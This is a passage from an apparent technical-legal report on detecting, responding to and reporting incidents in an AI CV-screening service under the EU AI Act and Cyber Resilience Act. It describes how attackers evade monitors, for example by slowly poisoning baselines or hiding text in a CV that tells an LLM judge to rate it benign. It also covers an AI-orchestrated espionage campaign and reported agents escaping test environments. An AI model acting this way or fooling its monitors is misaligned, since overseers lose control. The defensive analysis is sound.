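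Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, combined rules that need little computation with a language model. The rules select pending actions for closer review. The model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the preceding records and rates each selected action as benign, suspicious or malicious before the agent carries it out. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones flag the whole run. The team tested the method by replaying recorded office tasks in which agents had received malicious requests or made careless mistakes. Compared with auditing every action, the combination missed more unsafe runs but halved the false alarms and used 69% fewer tokens, the units of text that suppliers bill for.

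| Study | Test records | Detection | False alarms | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V3 | 600 from the clinic agent, half abnormal | 96.3% | About 3% | The same model alone: 77.7%, about 5% |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | 72, of which 38 contained violations | 94.7% | 11.8% | Keyword rule: 44.7%, 55.9%; model judging each step: 52.6%, 38.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 149, of which 81 were unsafe | 72.8% | 5.9% | Model auditing every action: 81.5%, 11.8% |

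The false-alarm rates are less stable than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues' rate was 24.2% on the runs they had set aside for validation. Their detection rate also includes records that the model supplier's safety filter refused to process, which the team counted as detections. Without these refusals, the rate could be as low as 55.6%. Some misses resulted from poor logging, because the records identified browser clicks by the page element's number instead of the text on the button.

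About half the records in each test were harmful, which makes the detectors look far more useful than they would be in practice. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, the combined method would produce about 59 false alerts for every 1,000 runs, and only one alert in eighty would be correct. Many detectors also produce results too late to prevent harm. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* compares nine agent detectors, four of which can produce a result while the agent is still running.

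### An espionage campaign found through usage monitoring

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state was using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Its roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The AI carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

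Judging each action separately would have done little to expose the attack. The attackers pretended to work for security companies that were testing defences, and their software divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At the peak of the attack, the group made thousands of requests at several operations per second, a rate no human operator could have kept up. The company does not specify which measurement led to the detection.

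Anthropic detected the campaign after a handful of intrusions had succeeded. It gives no start date for the campaign, so how long detection took is unknown. In the ten days after detecting it, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems for earlier detection.

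For the CV screener, the case is a strong argument for counting each account's actions over hours and days as well as judging them individually. It also shows that one company may see little of an attack, since Anthropic had records only of its own model's use. If somebody directed a similar agent at the CV screener, the agent's model supplier might see harmless-looking requests while the screener's provider saw what looked like a recruiter working unusually fast, so neither should rely on the other to detect the attack.

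### Misled baselines and misled judges

If an attacker is active while a detector is learning, the attacker's actions become part of the normal pattern. If a recruiter has favoured friends from the first day, those favours are part of the recruiter's personal baseline. An intruder can export a few more applications each week until a large export looks ordinary. *TraceAegis* seems particularly exposed to this, because Liu and colleagues designed it to let new data add relations between tools but never invalidate old ones. One malicious record in the training data could make its sequence of actions permanently acceptable. The provider can compare recruiters with colleagues in similar jobs as well as with their own past behaviour, and periodically rebuild the baseline from reviewed records.

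Slow changes also escape a detector that looks at each week separately. Suppose the average score of applicants returning from parental leave varies by chance with a standard error of 0.3 points a week, and an unannounced change to the supplier's model lowers it by 0.3 points. An alarm set at three standard errors would go off in only about 2% of weeks. A running total does better:

`S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (μ − x_t) − 0.15)`

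Here x_t is this week's average and μ is the average under the signed release. Each week the provider adds the shortfall to a running total, subtracts a small allowance and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. An alarm set at 1.5 points detects the change after about ten weeks on average. If nothing has changed and the weekly variations are independent, it raises a false alarm about once in 18 years. The provider must keep μ fixed, because a μ recalculated from recent weeks would fall along with x_t and hide the change.

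A legitimate update can set off the same alarms, because a new model may shift every score at once. Each log record includes the release that produced it, so the provider can keep a separate baseline for each release. It can build the new baseline before launch by running the release in the background on live applications. The order of events should change less than the scores. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) built diagrams of possible steps from the records of agents running on four language models. One combined diagram fitted the records of all four. This is limited evidence because the diagram was built from all four, but the separate diagrams were also very similar. Diagrams fitted records from other datasets poorly, which suggests that a detector trained on another company's agents would need retraining for the CV screener.

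Unlike rules and counts, a language-model judge can be influenced by text that an attacker writes for it. A CV might contain hidden text stating that the security team has already cleared the application and that any reviewer should rate it benign. A recruiter could write something similar in the reason field for an override. The log design described earlier gives some protection because it stores only a hash of the CV, but this also prevents a judge that sees only the log from finding the hidden text. The provider could run one judge on the structured fields alone and another on the full text, and investigate when they disagree. Neither judge should have access to tools or be able to cancel an alert from a fixed rule.

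Attackers can also exploit refusals. In one case that Zhang and colleagues examined, the supplier's filter refused to process a record because the task included the word "silently". If the CV screener held all messages after each refusal, an applicant could block a whole vacancy by putting phrases that trigger the filter in a CV. The provider should hold only the application concerned and send it to a person.

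In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Setting thresholds and planting test events

A threshold should depend on what happens after an alert. If an alert has probability *p* of being true, and a response costs C and would prevent harm worth H, the response is worthwhile when:

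`p × H > C`

Suppose a successful attack on the CV screener does €2,000 of harm, including harm to applicants. Five minutes of a reviewer's time costs €5, so an alert is worth reviewing if the chance that it is true exceeds 0.25%. Pausing all messages for an hour costs €300, so a pause is justified only if that chance exceeds 15%. In the earlier example, 1% of the raw alerts were true, which justifies a review but not a pause. For sessions with two alerts the figure is about 8%, still too low for a pause. After the second check it is 40%, which is high enough to justify one. The estimate of harm is the least certain of these numbers, and a provider that counts only its own losses will set it too low.

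The calculation also leaves out the effect of false alarms on people. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that a detector that keeps interrupting people who did nothing wrong "loses its users' trust within a day". So the provider should decide how many alerts its staff can examine properly, perhaps ten a day. It can then run the detector silently on a month of past records and find the threshold that would have produced that many alerts. To be reasonably confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.001%, it needs about 300,000 honest actions with no false alarms, or six days of the screener's current log.

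The provider has to use its own records for this. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless outputs from agents' tools, and the share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to over 90%. Performance on ordinary text did not predict this share. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of e-mails, but 30.1% of tool outputs in one collection and 66.9% in another.

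To estimate how many attacks the detector misses, the provider plants events of its own, because nobody knows how many attacks the past records contain. It can create a test vacancy with invented applicants, hide instructions in some of their CVs, make a burst of overrides from a test account and try to send an e-mail before anyone has released the list. It is important to keep these events out of real vacancies, where an invented applicant could take a real person's interview place. If the detector finds 57 of 60 planted events, its detection rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 86% and 98%. The rate for attacks that nobody thought to plant is unknown and probably lower.

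AISI followed a similar procedure with a monitor that detects when models cheat in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and estimated the miss rate from cases identified by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound.

The people who review alerts should not know which events are planted, so that the test measures their response as well as the software. Because of this secrecy, somebody could later dismiss a real attack as a test. The provider can prevent this by listing the planted events beforehand and adding a hash of the list to the tamper-evident log. It should repeat the test after every release and exclude the planted events from its baselines.

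### Which alerts pause the system

Acting on every alert is burdensome, and ignoring alerts makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for some time before acting on a signal. This suits a CV screener quite well because few applicants would notice if a rejection arrived two hours later. The service can queue all messages for that long, which gives the detector and its reviewers time to find and delete a suspicious e-mail before it is sent and cannot be recalled.

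| Response | Alerts that trigger it |
|---|---|
| Hold messages automatically | A component that does not match the signed release; a message without a recruiter's release; a gap in the log; a session with two alerts that the second check confirmed |
| Ask a person to look the same day | An unusual export; repeated refused tool calls; an adverse verdict from the language-model judge alone |
| Include in the weekly review | A recruiter's unusual number of overrides; a slow shift in scores |

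Most alerts in the top row come from exact rules, which are rarely wrong. Overrides are in the bottom row because blocks or instant alerts could discourage recruiters from correcting a bad ranking.

An automatic hold should cover as little as possible. A suspicious session justifies holding the messages for one vacancy or one account, while the service continues to accept applications. A prompt that does not match the signed release affects everyone, so the service should hold everything. An attacker may trigger alerts on purpose to stop the service, so somebody on call should be able to examine a hold within an hour. That person should not be the one whose account caused the alert, and the log should record who lifted the hold and why.

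## Preserving evidence and reporting after an incident

Suppose that at 09:10 on Tuesday 14 March 2028, the CV screener's anomaly detector raises an alert. On one of the provider's twelve servers, applicants returning from parental leave have scored about 12 points lower since Friday evening than in tests of the signed release. The engineer on call hashes the prompt loaded on that server and compares the hash with the one in the release manifest. They differ because the loaded file has an extra line instructing the model to treat a gap in employment as a lack of commitment.

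A fixed rule should have caught this on Friday, but the server copied the expected hash from a settings file into each log record instead of hashing the prompt it had loaded. Since then, the server has scored 4,300 applications, 260 of them from people returning from leave, for employers in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands, where the provider has its office.

### The first hour

At 09:15 the engineer pauses all outgoing messages and stops sending applications to the affected server, but leaves the server on. A restart would clear its memory, which may still hold traces of the intruder's session. The web form keeps accepting applications.

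The next task is to copy the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* ranks nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they decay, from the memory of the chips that run the model to the training data. The provider can't reach the chip memory, and the next request may overwrite it. The full text that the model received ranks second and is usually lost unless somebody logged it. The provider can rebuild most of this text from the stored CVs and job criteria and check it against the hashes in the log. But the altered prompt may exist only on this one server, so that file is the most urgent to save.

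By 09:40 the engineer has copied the prompt, the settings, the login records and the server's memory. The provider then signs a fresh checkpoint and has its witnesses countersign it, to record the current state of the log. A colleague copies the log, the build records and the manifests of the last two releases to storage that the engineers cannot write to. According to the login records, somebody used engineer e-017's account to change the prompt, so e-017 should not handle any of the copies. The provider adds a hash of each copy to the log, with the time and the name of whoever made it. These entries start a chain of custody, the record of everyone who has handled the evidence.

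The provider also has to suspend its own deletions, or its software might destroy an applicant's encryption key when a retention period ends during the investigation. The model supplier deletes its request records on its own schedule, so the provider asks it that morning to keep them. An authority can request the logs under Article 21(2) and the documents that demonstrate conformity under Article 21(1). The authority has to keep both confidential, so trade secrets are a poor reason to withhold them.

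### Informing employers and suspending use

Article 20(1) applies as soon as the provider has reason to think its system does not conform to the Act. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. The provider e-mails the affected employers at 09:50.

That message gives each employer reason to think that normal use of the screener may put fundamental rights at risk. The second sentence of Article 26(5) therefore requires it to inform the market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend use of the system. An employer that keeps collecting applications but ignores the rankings probably complies, since the risk comes from the scores. The article does not specify when use may resume. It would be sensible to wait until the provider has both shown that every server runs the signed release and rescored the affected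 applications.

If an employer identifies a serious incident first, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. It also treats a provider that does not answer within 24 hours as unreachable, in which case the employer takes over the provider's reporting duties. An employer that gets no answer from the provider over a weekend would therefore have to report the incident itself.

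### Correcting the system without destroying evidence

Article 20(1) requires immediate correction, but under Article 73(6), in Osborne Clarke's text, the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that involves "altering the AI system concerned" in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

This limit probably covers a rollback, even one meant only to stop harm, because the same paragraph lists corrective action as part of the investigation. The Commission's draft also gives broad examples of alterations, including software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, switching off monitoring tools, and modifying log files. On this reading, the limit protects the log too.

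The provider has to inform the authorities but does not have to wait for their permission, which lessens the conflict. At 10:20 it sends them a short message stating what it has found, what it has preserved and what it is about to change. It probably did not need to notify them before pausing the e-mails an hour earlier, because the pause left the prompt, the server and the log unchanged.

The limit covers only changes that may affect a later evaluation, so once the provider has preserved copies of the altered prompt and its surroundings, changing the live system destroys little evidence. A reversible release also means the provider doesn't have to repair the affected server. At 10:30 it builds a new server from the signed release and keeps the old one, disconnected, for the investigators. With neither a copy nor a release ready to install, it would have had to choose between overwriting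 the only evidence and shutting down the service until an authority had examined it.

The copies cannot include the language model, which only the supplier has. The provider therefore asks the supplier not to retire the version in use and runs its comparison the same day. It scores the 260 applications with both prompts on an isolated system with the e-mail tool disconnected. The scores from the altered prompt match those in the log to within a point on average. The approved prompt gives scores 12 points higher, which would have put 41 of the applicants on a shortlist. Of these, 29 have already received a rejection, and the rejections for the other 12 are still in the paused queue. By 13:00 the provider can give each employer a list of names.

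### Whether the incident is serious, and for whom the clock runs

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
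- serious harm to property or the environment.

Most people who take long parental leave are women, so the altered prompt probably discriminates indirectly by sex, which EU employment law forbids. The causal link holds even though a recruiter released each list. The Commission's draft gives a very similar example of indirect causation, in which a system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity and the employer pursues only the rest.

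An incident affecting only 41 people may still be reportable. The draft would make infringements of fundamental rights reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". However, it acknowledges that the definition does not use the word "serious" for this kind of harm, and the draft's own recruitment example has no minimum number of people. Even if the infringement is not reportable on this basis, Article 20(2) separately requires the provider to inform the authorities immediately of a system that presents a risk, regardless of scale.

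| Type of incident | Latest date for the report | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days after becoming aware | 29 March |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 24 March |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 16 March |

These dates are outer limits. The provider must generally report immediately after establishing a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The comparison of the two prompts had established this by 13:00 on Tuesday, so waiting until 29 March would breach Article 73(2). Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report, so the provider can report the 41 cases that afternoon and state that it does not yet know who the intruder was.

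The two-day limit may apply in any case. An infringement can count as widespread if it harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the provider's own, and the rejected applicants live in Germany and Austria as well as the Netherlands. The Commission's draft describes collective interests as those that a group shares, and gives public health and the environment as examples. Equal treatment in hiring is narrower than these but seems to fit the description. The provider of a hosted service with customers in several countries should therefore plan to report within two days. If the same fault occurred in software installed at one employer, the provider would usually have fifteen days.

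It is less clear whose knowledge starts the reporting period. Article 73 counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, but the draft mentions only the provider when it describes the 15-day limit. If a German recruiter had noticed on Monday that no returning parent was reaching the shortlists, the two-day limit might expire on Wednesday. The contract should require employers to report such suspicions to the provider the same day.

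The report goes to the authorities of the member states where the incident occurred, here probably all three. They must notify the Commission immediately, inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures within seven days. The intruder could probably read applicants' data too. If the employers are responsible for that data, they must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR. Where the Cyber Resilience Act applies, a first warning is due within 24 hours, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

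### Guidance that is still a draft

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025), dated 26 September 2025, invited comments until 7 November. Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, lists incident reporting among the guidance planned for 2026. But Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

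The draft is unfinished. The space for explaining when a provider should communicate with a notified body is blank, and most of the discussion of overlap with other reporting laws is postponed. The draft's 24-hour limits and large-scale test are not in the Act, so a provider should treat the limits as prudent targets and be wary of relying on the test.

*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. This may be formally correct, because the article is not in the chapter that the July amendment postponed. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so it probably won't affect the CV screener until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

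### What investigators can establish with different access

*AI Forensics* classifies investigators by their level of access. White-box (full) access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box (partial) access covers the deployed system, including its prompts, logs, settings and tool calls, but not the model's internals. Black-box (outside) access is limited to inputs, outputs and timing.

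| Access | Who has it here | What they can establish | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Model supplier | Whether the weights changed or contain a backdoor | Which prompt the provider had approved |
| Partial | Provider | When the prompt changed, its effect on scores, and who lost a place | Whether the model has a hidden fault of its own |
| Outside | Rejected applicants, or an authority without the logs | A pattern in the rejections | The cause of the pattern |

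The paper illustrates these levels with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's maker traces this to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can rule out some causes and reaches medium confidence. A regulator working from outside can show that the assistant behaves harmfully, but not why, and reaches only low confidence. The paper offers its method as a starting point and does not test it on real investigations.

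How confidently a company can explain an incident depends on its access to the component that failed, which may not be the model. In the CV screener, the cause is a line in the prompt, so the provider can explain the incident better than the supplier, who could study the weights for months and find nothing wrong. Nobody knows at the outset which component failed, so the provider should ask for the supplier's records even when the prompt seems the obvious cause.

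The system may also change before outside investigators examine it. A rejected applicant could test the system by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a year of parental leave, but from Tuesday afternoon the test would find nothing, because the altered prompt is no longer in use. An authority can avoid this problem by requesting the logs and checking them against the countersigned checkpoints.

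### Conclusions that fail without the model version

Suppose the provider had used the supplier's general name for its latest model without recording the version. An authority repeats the comparison in June, after the supplier has moved to a new model.

| Conclusion | Without the model version |
|---|---|
| The server ran an unapproved prompt from Friday to Tuesday | Stands, because it rests on the saved file and the login records |
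| 29 of the listed applicants received a rejection | Stands, because it rests on the log |
| The extra line lowered scores by 12 points | Fails, because the new model may react differently to that line |
| 41 applicants would otherwise have made a shortlist | Fails, because nobody can reproduce the scores they should have had |
| The supplier's model did not contribute | Fails, because the model may have changed that weekend too |

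The authority could still prove that somebody tampered with the system, but not who was harmed or how badly. The applicants need that information to get their interviews or claim compensation.

Recording the supplier's version name is a large improvement, but the provider must trust the supplier that the name is accurate. *AI Forensics* calls for model version attestation, which would verifiably link each output to the model, settings and retrieval data that produced it, but there is no standard way to provide this yet. In the meantime, the provider can log the results of its hourly test for model changes. If the test found no change between the release tests and Tuesday's comparison, the logged results support the claim that the same model produced all the scores.

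### The EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first prominent use of the Act's investigative powers after an incident concerns model suppliers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and broken into other organisations' systems. In October, after finding the documents that the companies had disclosed voluntarily insufficient, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen, who said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

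The Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, but on 6 December the Commission still said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may be able to rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before release, but not real-world testing. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, noted that it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test.

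Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because of the exemption. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office, but this doesn't settle whether it had to.

The Act's wording supports Küsters where a model was never released. It defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. The supplier's duties under Article 55 also begin only when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible as an unreleased research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The exemption would be much harder to invoke for a model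 already on the market. The Commission may instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research, a possibility mentioned in Stanciuc's account.

The CV-screening provider could face the same question if an unreleased version in a closed test sent rejections to real applicants because somebody had left the e-mail tool connected. Article 73 might not apply, since it covers only systems on the market. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply to the rejections, because Article 2(8) requires exempt testing to comply with other EU law.

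## Demonstrating compliance through standards, certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

A provider that starts selling a CV screener in December 2027 must first show that the system meets Articles 8 to 15. For recruitment, as for most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this check itself.

### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, without a notified body, for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include education, employment and credit scoring. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that development and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. An authority may first see the evidence years later, after a complaint, so the evidence should be able to convince a sceptical reader who doesn't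 know the system.

In Osborne Clarke's text of Article 43(1), the provider of a biometric system under point 1 may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are late. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, a notified body must assess its quality management system and documentation. Most of the standards are still drafts, so a company selling cameras that search a station for wanted faces would need a notified body if the duties applied today. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

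Products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys, follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added to it. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. The European Union's amending act keeps this option, but only for manufacturers that have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the high-risk requirements of the AI Act. According to its recital 20, a high-risk AI component does not automatically make a notified body necessary. Until the AI standards are finished, however, no manufacturer can meet the condition for self-assessment.

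### What the technical file contains

Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation. The table shows the points that bear most on cybersecurity, testing and changes.

| Point | Required content | Evidence for the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a), 1(c) | The system's version, its relation to earlier versions, and any update requirements | Release manifests |
| 2(a) | Use of other companies' pre-trained systems and tools | The supplier's model version and the written agreement |
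| 2(g) | Test procedures, measures and signed reports | Scores for the 400 pairs of test CVs; results of attack tests |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | The gateway, signing keys, witnesses and alert rules |
| 6 | Changes over the system's life | Proposals, approvals and reasons for not repeating the assessment |
| 9 | The post-market monitoring system and plan | Thresholds, weekly reviews and who responds to alerts |

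Point 2(h) consists only of the phrase "cybersecurity measures put in place", but Article 11(1) requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance. A list of security products would show only that the provider bought them, so for each measure the provider should state which attack it addresses and include a test result.

Point 7 matters most while standards are missing. Its original wording, reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX (2024), requires the provider to list the harmonised standards it has applied. A provider that has applied none must describe its own solutions in detail and list any other standards and specifications it used. For the CV screener, these could include the public checkpoint format for its log and the OpenSSF format for signing releases.

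Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may provide a simplified version of the Annex IV information, but only on a form that the Commission has yet to create. The amended Article 11(1) sets no deadline for the form, so a small provider should start on the full version.

### The draft standards on cybersecurity and logging

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. Under Article 40(1), it gives a presumption of conformity only after the Official Journal has published the standard's reference, and only for the requirements the standard covers.

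A joint committee of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC prepared the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, dated May 2026. The full text is for sale, and a free sample of CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the contents list, scope and definitions. The draft's structure follows Article 15(5), with separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five AI-specific problems the article lists, such as data poisoning. Another clause covers generative models.

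Several definitions fit the CV screener well. Under them, hidden text in a CV is an "indirect prompt injection", and tampering with the reference documents a model retrieves is data poisoning, even if no model is trained on them. A system's configuration includes its prompt. Detection can rely on deviations from expected operation, which describes the use of a statistical baseline reasonably well.

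However, the draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, which protects the ordinary computers, networks and software beneath an AI system. The German standards institute DIN lists the draft's contents in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and no clause title mentions logs or updates. The testing clause has a part on "life cycle triggers", which may well include updates. A provider that followed the finished standard could probably claim the presumption for its defences against hidden instructions, but it would still need other evidence for its passwords, signing keys and log server. The draft also adopts the Act's focus on unauthorised third parties, so it is unlikely to require protection against the provider's own administrators.

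The draft logging standard prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines integrity as accuracy and completeness and has a clause titled "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". The free sample of the draft does not mention tamper evidence, hashes or witnesses, and a clause with that title could equally be about plain access control. The sample therefore does not establish that the coming standard will require tamper-evident logs.

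The draft is more definite about versions. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it operated "in conformity with the version placed on the market". The manifest hash in each of the CV screener's records makes this check possible. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event, such as when a rejection is sent without a recruiter releasing it.

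Providers must also match the level of traceability to the possible harm. If a harm is irreversible, they must keep the logs until somebody can identify and attribute it. An applicant who loses a job because of a wrong score rarely gets it back, which is another reason to keep the CV screener's logs longer than six months. Other clauses cover events that indicate a substantial modification, help the provider's post-market monitoring or help the employer monitor the system. The contents list also includes "continual reassessment" of which events to log.

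The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which makes some or all of that standard's content a requirement. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard, still in preparation, on logging for AI systems. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, it requires a clear logging strategy for each system and includes a sample data structure. It seems to explain how to build a log, while prEN 18229-1 adds what the AI Act requires the log to contain. A provider could use ISO/IEC 24970 as a design guide now, but following it alone would not give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

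EN 18286, the quality management standard published in October 2026, is the standard closest to Article 17's duty to have written procedures for updates, but following it may not give a presumption of conformity with that article. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives a presumption only for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 17 is in Section 3. However, a sentence that the July amendment added to Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections, so Parliament and Council apparently thought one existed. The provider should therefore keep its approvals and test reports even if it follows EN 18286 fully.

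### An accelerated timetable

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act's standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts already involved to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that the national members approve during the public enquiry (a period for comments and a first vote) can skip the formal vote that normally follows. Comments from the enquiry are then considered for the next version. This saves months, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

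Neither draft seems likely to meet the target. The enquiry on the cybersecurity draft opened on 7 May 2026 and the enquiry on the logging draft on 28 May. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry from the Serbian standards institute, gives 27 July as the end of the logging enquiry. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the cybersecurity draft, still lists it at the enquiry stage, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. The logging standard is planned for 30 May 2027. No result of either enquiry seems to have appeared by early December.

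Even if these dates hold, the logging standard will come out only six months before the duties apply, and the Commission must assess it before publishing its reference. A provider that waits for the presumption of conformity will have to redesign its log in a hurry. It would do better to build to the draft's definitions and correct the details later.

Private organisations write these standards, although the standards affect what millions of job applicants can later prove. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained that the Commission was not doing enough to make the drafting process transparent, inclusive and accountable. According to the European Commission's reply, the Ombudsman asked detailed questions about these issues, including the Commission's own review of the standards. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration,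 because the Commission had taken concrete steps. Small providers still have to buy the drafts to find out what "log protection" will involve.

### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, from routers to accounting software. Under its Article 12(1), a high-risk AI system that is also such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act's Article 15 on three conditions:

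- The product meets the security requirements in Part I of Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet Part II of that annex.
- The product's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

The requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply separately, and so do those on logging and human oversight.

In July 2026, Parliament and Council repeated this rule in the AI Act as Article 42(3). Under that article, if the conditions are met, the systems "shall be deemed to comply" with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. But Recital 19 limits this effect to requirements that the declaration of conformity covers.

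If a declaration covers passwords, encryption and updates but omits poisoned data and hidden instructions, a provider cannot use it to claim that it has met all the cybersecurity requirements. The end of Article 42(3), quoted alone, might seem to support that claim, but the article also refers to the three conditions. It is unclear whether the declaration could still count in part. Under recital 19, it would count for passwords, encryption and updates only. On a strict reading of the third condition, it would not count at all, because it does not demonstrate the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires. A provider can avoid the question by covering AI-specific attacks in the declaration, but it then has to do the work for Article 15 anyway, so the route mainly saves paperwork.

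The AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers both its own requirements and those of the Cyber Resilience Act, so a provider using internal control can assess them together. For certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as some network protection software, that act's own procedures apply to its requirements instead.

The two acts overlap only partly on logs, updates and incidents:

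| Subject | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Protect data, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised, and report corruption | Resist outsiders who try to alter the system |
| Recording | Record and monitor relevant internal activity, with an opt-out for the user | Record events automatically, with no opt-out |
| Updates | Distribute security updates securely, automatically by default where applicable | Have written procedures for modifications |
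| Incident reports | First warning within 24 hours for exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents; fuller notice within 72 hours | Serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days at the latest |

The integrity requirement goes further than Article 15(5) in one respect, because it depends on what the user has authorised. The CV screener's user is the employer, so if one of the provider's administrators edits the employer's records without the employer's permission, the change is unauthorised even though the administrator is not an outsider. Where the Cyber Resilience Act applies, it therefore arguably requires some protection against the operator. The requirement depends on the product's risks, so it does not necessarily call for witnesses.

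The opt-out lets an employer turn off the activity recording that only the Cyber Resilience Act requires, but not the log required by Article 12 of the AI Act. The provider should therefore keep the two separate and let the opt-out control only extra diagnostic records. The provider should also log each use of the opt-out, since an intruder with an administrator's password would probably try it early on.

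The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of substantial modification lacks the AI Act's exception for changes planned in the initial assessment. A planned release could therefore be an ordinary update under the AI Act but a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA*, a law firm's copy of the article. That is nine days after the AI Act's duties begin for the CV screener. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the matching AI Act provision, but that provision is of little use until Article 12 applies. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties started before Article 12, on 11 September 2026.

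### Hosted services and certificates

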